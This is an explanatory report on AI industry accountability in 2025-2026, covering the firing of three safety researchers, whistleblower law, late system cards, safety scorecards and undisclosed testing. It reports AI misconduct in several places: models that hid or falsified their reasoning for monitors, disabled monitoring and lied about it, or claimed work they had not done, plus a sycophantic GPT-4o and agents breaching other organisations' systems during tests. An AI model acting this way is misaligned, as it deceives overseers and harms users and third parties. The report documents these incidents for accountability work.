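Korbak, who had been pleased to be allowed to complain, lost his job within three weeks. OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had parted with Korbak, Balesni and Wang for mishandling sensitive information.

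All three had worked on preserving the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't read. He discussed the idea with Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist of Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it.

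On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that left less of its reasoning visible. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete their messages to Greenblatt automatically. About a week later the company called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

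| Employee | The employee's account | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply a leak and denies one | The same |
| Wang | OpenAI told her it was because she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

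Two of the three researchers connect their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that he believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

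OpenAI says it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It told KJZZ that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken its policies more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also cited a "pattern of misconduct", but The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that it hasn't published the details.

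Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had the job of talking to METR and still have broken a rule about how to do it. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along, so he may also have broken a rule that nobody had clearly explained. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the rule and describing the breach, though legal reasons may prevent it.

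Many outsiders have sided with the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that OpenAI did at least tell Aschenbrenner which action he was fired for. This record is a fair reason for suspicion, but it can't show what happened in October 2026.

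The effect of a dismissal on other employees depends less on the true reason for it than on what they think the reason was. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he has an obvious interest in the matter. But the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissal. An employee who doesn't know which act led to it has to avoid anything like the possible causes, including conversations the company wants her to have.

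The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in a memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

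OpenAI kept working with METR, which in November became one of four organisations to supply embedded evaluators. Staff may still find it hard to speak freely to the evaluators. Those from Apollo Research, another of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that the evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees.

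### Warnings without names

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that the models were difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

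Almost no one but insiders can describe these models, because no customer has used them and no system card covers them. Insiders' claims are also the hardest to check. Mills doesn't name her sources, and the article relies on their accounts, without test data. "Many" employees could mean a few dozen or a few thousand. Insiders may also overstate a technology's danger because they fear it, or its power because they helped build it.

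Public statements support some of the account, though they don't show that a model is impossible to control. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is fragile and getting worse.

The companies didn't deny the report in their replies to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". With that second statement, Anthropic conceded an important point to the critics, some of whose colleagues had suggested deploying the most capable models only internally.

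Employees had posted their fears under their own names in September, but Mills's sources in November spoke anonymously. The dismissals may have made people more careful, but this change is weak evidence of it. Staff who describe confidential models to a reporter nearly always ask for anonymity, whereas a personal estimate of the chance of disaster reveals no secrets. Anonymous warnings can still inform the public, but they are less helpful to a colleague deciding whether to speak, because she can't tell who has already spoken or what happened to them.

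### What the law protects

The United States has no federal law written to protect AI whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants but not employees of private companies. Other laws protect some private employees who report violations, but an employee who thinks a lawful release is dangerous may have no violation to report.

California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the danger breaks no other law. It protects staff whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with the power to act inside the company. A post on social media wouldn't qualify, and a Signal message to a nonprofit doesn't appear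 to either.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal properly with a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

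Even under a good law, it would be hard to prove why a company fired someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the decision. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, observe that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. A company that fires a known critic for a good reason will also struggle to convince people that it had one.

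### What insiders owe the rest of us

People outside AI companies argue about whether insiders should work there at all, and whether they deserve blame for staying.

Greenblatt, who now works at METR, doesn't think there is a strong norm against speeding up a technology that might kill everyone if the person doing it sincerely believes it will benefit the world. He does think there are strong norms against hiding that you are doing this and against making the risk sound smaller than you believe it is. On this view, many leaders of AI companies are breaking existing norms unless they have been frank about the danger, while ordinary employees mostly aren't. He thinks social pressure might do some good, but he expects little from treating people as wicked for something most of society doesn't condemn. He holds all these views tentatively.

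His position is hard to put into practice because judging an executive's candour requires knowing what the executive says in private, and usually only insiders know that. Coxon's most damaging claim relied on such knowledge. A norm of candour for leaders therefore depends on employees who are willing to contradict them, which gives ordinary staff a larger duty than Greenblatt's account might suggest.

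Others want to stigmatize the work itself. They argue that people judge individuals as well as abstract risks, so a critic who warns of extinction but stays friendly with those creating the risk will seem insincere. They also think that years of polite discussion between safety experts and developers have failed, and that high pay makes it easy for employees to ignore their doubts. Some would ostracize employees, but welcome them back once they had quit and told the public what they knew. More moderate critics would condemn the work without calling the workers evil, because people who are called evil have little reason to keep talking.

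They also have an answer to Greenblatt's point about existing norms. Norms change partly because some people start to enforce a better one before most of society accepts it, as the Quakers who turned against slaveholding did. Those Quakers would have achieved nothing if they had waited for the norm to exist first. Greenblatt may well be right about today's norms, but that doesn't settle which new ones people should try to create.

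A different objection is that stigma drives away the people who could dissent from within. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had taken the job because he was worried about the risks, said in one of these arguments that such attacks did not make him want to talk to the people making them. Hirschman's theory gives a reason to take this objection seriously. Stigma is most likely to drive out employees with a troubled conscience, and the company might then replace them with people who don't mind.

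Many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, and by May only three of ten researchers and managers who had contributed to one safety announcement were still there. But Korbak, Balesni and Wang all joined or rejoined afterwards, and they were central to the Hugging Face investigation and the pacing letter. If stigma had kept them away, METR might not have had such helpful people to talk to.

But people who stay can persuade themselves that they have more influence than they do. Hirschman thought this had happened to American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in their posts. Coxon worked on making models more capable, not safer, and he had more effect by leaving than he probably would have had by staying.

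Who does the condemning probably matters too. On Appiah's account, people feel shame before those whose respect they want. An engineer can dismiss a stranger who calls her evil more easily than a colleague who did the same job and has just resigned. Coxon addressed his last post to other researchers and asked them whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

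## How outsiders check releases against promises

Outsiders rarely see the tests and arguments that employees can describe, but they can compare what a company promised with what it published. To check whether a system card was on time, they need only the date people could first use the model and the date the card appeared. In 2025, outsiders made this comparison for prominent models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, and each time found the card late or missing.

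### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists two later promises by Google, which accepted a similar G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

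xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

The White House text set no deadline for the reports. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, some people therefore argue that a card doesn't have to appear on the same day as the model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as a "preview" and called it its most capable model yet. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* soon pointed out that Google had published no system card and that its announcement didn't mention safety. On 2 April, Google told *Fortune* that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report still hadn't appeared a week later, when Nolan and Kahn published their article, and Google hadn't answered their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested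 the model.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, three weeks after the launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the six-page card "meager". He thought the test results might be missing because Google hadn't finished its safety tests before the release, or because it had finished them but decided to publish nothing until the model left preview. The first explanation would be much more worrying, but outsiders couldn't tell which was true. Google said any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

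A longer report followed in late June, about three months after the launch. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they asked Google to treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable and name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had not been willing to confirm in April. It didn't say when the institute ran its tests.

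### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card. An OpenAI spokesperson said there would be no card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, excerpted by AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, but Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though not enough to stop its release. Without a new report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1's risks were high enough to stop a release.

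OpenAI could argue from the wording of its promise that GPT-4.1 was exempt. The July 2023 version covers models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1 was exempt if "current" means the day of release, but clearly covered if it means July 2023, when the text gave GPT-4 as an example of the frontier. The first reading seems more natural, but it would also exempt any new model slightly weaker than the best one on the market, however widely people used it.

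SplxAI, a company that sells adversarial testing, ran its own tests of GPT-4.1. It found the model three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reports. SplxAI benefits commercially from alarming results, but others with access to the model could check them. In May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a Safety Evaluations Hub web page, where it promised to publish its internal results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

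### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The programmer Simon Willison noticed almost at once that it had no model card, and wrote in his blog that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok (Willison (2025) was mainly complaining about the chatbot's recent racist posts). Researchers at rival companies then objected publicly. Futurism quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who named four other companies that customarily publish cards, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the release "reckless".

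Barak's own employer had released a model without a system card three months earlier. This doesn't make his criticism wrong, but it shows that a norm is easier to enforce against a rival than against one's own company.

xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Its card for Grok 4 carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI also published a safety policy that month. According to Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, the company broke the policy almost immediately by releasing another model, Grok Code Fast 1. The watchdog AI Lab Watch was again checking a release against the company's own documents.

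| Model | Who objected early | Company's answer | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A newsletter, then Fortune | A report was on its way | 16 April 2025, with a longer report in June | Three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 | AI researchers and the press | The model was not at the frontier | None announced | Not applicable |
| Grok 4 | A programmer, then researchers at rival companies | It had tested the model internally | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |

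Google disputed when its safety report was due, and OpenAI disputed whether its model needed one, but neither denied that developers owe the public safety reports. In Bicchieri's terms, the normative expectation survived, since both companies still behaved as if people expected a report, but the empirical expectation weakened, because each missing report gave other companies more reason to think they could skip theirs.

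The effect of the criticism is harder to establish. Google had promised a report before Fortune's article appeared, although it made the promise in reply to Fortune's questions. xAI might have published its card in August even without the criticism. The GPT-4.1 case shows most clearly how little outsiders could do, since OpenAI gave its reason and stuck to it.

### Releases in 2026

The same divide between companies continued in 2026. Forkast's news article *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5* contrasts xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that OpenAI published a detailed card for GPT-5.6 that described the model claiming to have done work it hadn't done, and that Anthropic has published safety documents for every model since Claude 2.

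SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast found no model card at launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company might have broken California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report with a new model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* was online by 17 July, so the delay was at most nine days, compared with six weeks for Grok 4. The threat of a penalty may have hurried the company, but two releases are too few to establish that.

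In August, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) called Grok 4.6 the company's second release in a row without a card. Grok 4.5 had a card by then, so the claim that Grok 4.6 lacked one needs better evidence.

Publication dates can be hard to check. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date on which Google published or last updated each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that date is 27 June 2025. A reader relying on it would think the card was three months late, although the first version appeared three weeks after the release. The opposite mistake is also possible if a company replaces a card without keeping the old version. A reliable count of late cards in 2026 would require archived copies of every company's pages from the day of each release. The scattered reports above can't provide such a count, and they leave out most of Google's and Meta's releases.

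### Scoring the White House commitments

Some outsiders score companies on many practices at once instead of following single releases. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on public reporting, for example, became seven indicators, including whether a company reports a model's limitations and whether it reports safety evaluations. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

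The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it, and the companies never promised to publish proof, except in the commitment on public reporting. Several companies that scored zero hardly develop models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and partly blame the commitments, which applied the same vague wording to very different businesses.

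None of the 30 indicators concerns timing, so a company could presumably earn the same points for a card published three weeks late as for one published on release day. The scores also predate the cases above. OpenAI had the highest score and Google one of the six highest, but within four months of the cut-off each had released a major model without a card.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

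Wang and colleagues borrowed their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
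| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 |

For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Each developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. Asking directly and publishing the answers seems to have increased disclosure quickly, at least for facts that developers could reveal with little downside.

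The average then fell by about 18 points in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers replaced many indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two averages alone don't show whether companies became more secretive, since a harder test and a different set of companies could also lower the average.

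### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, press reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+ and 0 for an F, and averaged them first within each area and then across areas.

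| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | No |

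The institute admits that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't always distinguish a company with poor safety from one that publishes little. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't reconstruct a score.

Critics also question the institute's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be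 done safely. A company could have good safety practices and still disagree with that statement.

The survey and the statement are two of ten indicators in one of six areas. If every indicator in that area counted equally, each would be worth at most about 0.07 points of the overall score (4.3 divided by 60). That is far too little to explain Anthropic's lead over Mistral, but it is more than the 0.01 points by which Z.ai, which answered the survey, leads Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Small differences in score therefore mean little, and the larger ones probably don't depend on those two indicators. The experts' general outlook could still have affected every grade.

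Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safeguards. This is a fair objection to grading the safeguards a model comes with. It is a less convincing answer to the institute's main recommendation, that Mistral publish a full safety framework, because a company can do that whether or not its models are open.

The scorecards measure different things, so a company can do well on one and badly on another. IBM ranked first for transparency in 2025, but it was one of the 11 companies that scored zero for evidence of protecting model weights. xAI did badly on both the transparency index and the institute's index, which is stronger evidence than either result alone.

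### Whether scoring changes conduct

The Future of Life Institute hopes that making companies' practices comparable will put "reputational pressure" on them. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had answered it after showing little interest at first. Tegmark has a stake in the claim, and companies can answer a survey without changing their practices. xAI, which had answered in earlier rounds, didn't respond this time.

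Older schemes offer better evidence, because researchers have had years to study them. In 1998, after a television investigation secretly filmed restaurant kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. They also compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and concluded that grading had reduced admissions in Los Angeles by 20%. The study became a standard argument for disclosure.

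Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader checked that conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more complete data. Before grading began, southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high and would have fallen with or without the grades. When the researchers ran the same comparison on other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. They concluded that the evidence didn't support the 20% reduction.

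This criticism is about illness, so the rise in inspection scores may still be real. But scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become reluctant to deny a restaurant an A over a single point. A graded industry may improve on what graders measure without making anyone safer.

The same could happen with AI. Los Angeles inspectors could walk into a kitchen, whereas the institute's experts mostly read what companies have written about themselves. A company could therefore raise its grade by writing a better framework, without changing anything else. Restaurant customers also saw the grade at the door as they were deciding where to eat, while people choosing a chatbot don't see a safety grade unless they look for one.

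The American chemical industry's association started the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Member companies promised to follow codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. In its early years the programme had no outside inspection and no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), used legally required reports of toxic emissions to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Because companies chose whether to join, the result can't prove that joining slowed their progress,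 but it is good evidence that outsiders could learn little from membership about which companies were improving.

The White House commitments had the same weakness, since Wang and colleagues found no mechanism for monitoring them and no penalty for ignoring them. Companies that signed early tended to score higher, and the top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But those companies are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write the documents that the scoring gives credit for. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because they had a measure of pollution that didn't depend on membership. AI has no comparable measure of harm or risk that every developer must report, so nobody can yet run the same test on AI commitments.

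These studies suggest that outside scoring can get companies to publish more, especially when researchers ask for specific facts, and can make a missing document embarrassing. They offer much weaker evidence that scoring makes products safer. Scoring probably works best when the scorer can check the facts and customers or governments use the results. So far, AI scorers can check little, and customers and governments make little use of their scorecards. The scorecards could still help regulators decide what to require, even if companies ignored them.

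### The public as examiner

Public distrust of AI companies does not depend on scorecards. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59% of American adults surveyed in August 2024 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed, so the public's view is hard to dismiss as ignorance. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety even if the rules slowed development. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack and the resignations of 2026, so they may understate current distrust.

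People who distrust AI companies often use their products anyway. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) notes that surveys around the world consistently find people both concerned and excited about AI. There is no sign that many customers left Google over a late system card.

A poll about AI companies in general also gives no single company a reason to behave better than its rivals. If the public thinks badly of all of them, whether a company publishes its card on time has little effect on its reputation. Scorecards are meant to solve this problem by rating companies separately, but they work only if the public pays attention to them and is willing to change its mind.

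In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and five colleagues asked whether people oppose AI because of its effects or because they think it is simply wrong. They first studied American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, which treated AI as a moral matter about as often as they did vaccines and genetically modified food. This moral language surged after products such as ChatGPT launched.

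Researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most people didn't oppose these uses. Most of those who did said their view wouldn't change even if AI proved beneficial. Opinions on the different uses were closely related, and a single general attitude to AI explained them better than separate judgements about each use. People who scored higher on this attitude used AI less, in some cases more than a year and a half later.

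Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, thinks moralization makes people ignore evidence and treat an open question as settled, according to a Heterodox Academy notice for his talk. The results don't quite establish that. The survey asked people to imagine that AI had turned out well, and someone who doesn't believe this could happen may just repeat their present opinion. Others may object on principle. Someone who opposes AI art because developers trained it on artists' work without permission has no reason to change their mind when the pictures improve. The paper was still under review in 2026, according to the notes to a podcast, *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*.

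Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) worries in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* that these critics leave the discussion just when it needs them. Some readers replied that it may be harder to get AI companies to put responsibility ahead of profit than to get critics to keep talking, and correctly noted that the studies don't compare the two. Moral opposition may also arise partly because companies don't listen to milder objections.

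The research covers uses of AI, not how companies test and release it, so it can't show how many people think it wrong to release a model without a safety report. But if opposition to AI is one general attitude, it will do little to enforce a specific norm such as timely system cards. Someone who rejects all AI will be no happier with a company that publishes its safety tests. She may vote for a politician who promises to restrict the whole industry, which would pressure careful and careless developers alike.

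The majority who don't oppose AI could in principle reward a careful company, but they need someone to tell them when a card is missing. Most of the people who noticed missing cards in 2025 were specialists, and some worked for competitors. On Appiah's account of honour, being caught by these specialists may be enough to embarrass a developer, as long as it wants the respect of other AI researchers more than a quick release.

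## Undisclosed testing: how visibility and evidence change the response

Outsiders can spot a missing system card because they know when the model came out, but undisclosed testing has no public date, and the only clear record of it may be a log on the company's own servers. Nobody can object to the testing until someone discovers it, which took from hours to several months in eight cases from 2025 and 2026.

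Two of the eight cases are mainly useful for comparison. Grok's sexualised images came from a public product, and GPT-4o's flattery came from an ordinary update, so anyone could see what the models were doing.

### Conduct that users could see

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to VentureBeat (2025), it also supported delusions and destructive ideas. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and complaints spread within days. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

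OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the launch, some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of these results, which it later called the wrong decision. The public complaints largely confirmed the testers' suspicions, but were much harder for OpenAI to overrule.

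The A/B test closely resembles the invented homework assistant trials described earlier. OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to announce even subtle updates, and in some cases to invite volunteers to try a model early. It didn't promise to tell users when they were part of an A/B test. Users had complained about the flattery, which they could see, but few could have known whether they had been in the test.

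Grok's images were just as visible. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. On 9 January 2026 X limited the image tool to paying customers, and a few days later it said Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes. By then regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

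X took about two weeks to act, whereas OpenAI took a few days to address a milder problem. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's flattery annoyed OpenAI's own customers. The women in Grok's images often didn't use Grok, and its users had asked for the images. Companies seem to respond quickly to visible harm when the people who object are customers they want to keep, but otherwise it may take a regulator to make them act.

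### Tests that ran in public unnoticed

People can also see a test without recognising it as one. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posed as humans, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another AI model first guessed a user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

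The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended. The moderators announced it on 26 April 2025 and listed the AI accounts so users could check whether they had argued with one. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers, whose names the moderators kept private, dropped their plan to publish, and the university promised stricter ethical review. Before the experiment, its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules.

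This response was fast partly because universities had accepted for decades that research on people needs their consent. Critics only had to show that the researchers hadn't asked for it.

Meta's case was harder for ordinary users to judge. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version near the top of the ranking was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta had mentioned this in the small print of its announcement. The site's operators said Meta hadn't understood their policy as they intended it. They changed the policy and added the downloadable version, which ranked far lower.

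Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by academics and by employees of Cohere, a rival developer, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Suppose, for illustration, that all 27 are equally good, but luck in the voting moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The top-scoring variant will then look about 20 points better than it is. If the site counts fresh votes after the release, most of that advantage disappears, though the company has still learned which style voters prefer.

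The site allowed private testing, and its operators rejected much of the paper's criticism. Competitors and anyone who chose a model by its rank lost out, but none of them could point to a specific harm. Most of the objections came from specialists, and the main result was a clearer rule on one website.

### Tests inside the companies

In the four hidden cases of 2026, AI models reached other people's computer systems while their developers were testing them or using them internally. The companies' customers saw nothing unusual.

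Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the same week it detected the intrusion. It had recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. It reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model was responsible. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack without naming an operator. OpenAI came forward as the operator on 21 July. According to an article from The Conversation in Mint, OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until days after Hugging Face contained it.

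Hugging Face could therefore show what had happened, and OpenAI could show whose agents had done it. Assembling Hugging Face's evidence took skill. When the company tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests looked like an attack, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. A smaller company might have been unable to reconstruct events, and if OpenAI had kept quiet, the attacker might still be anonymous.

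According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had detected the activity. Anthropic didn't name any of the three organisations.

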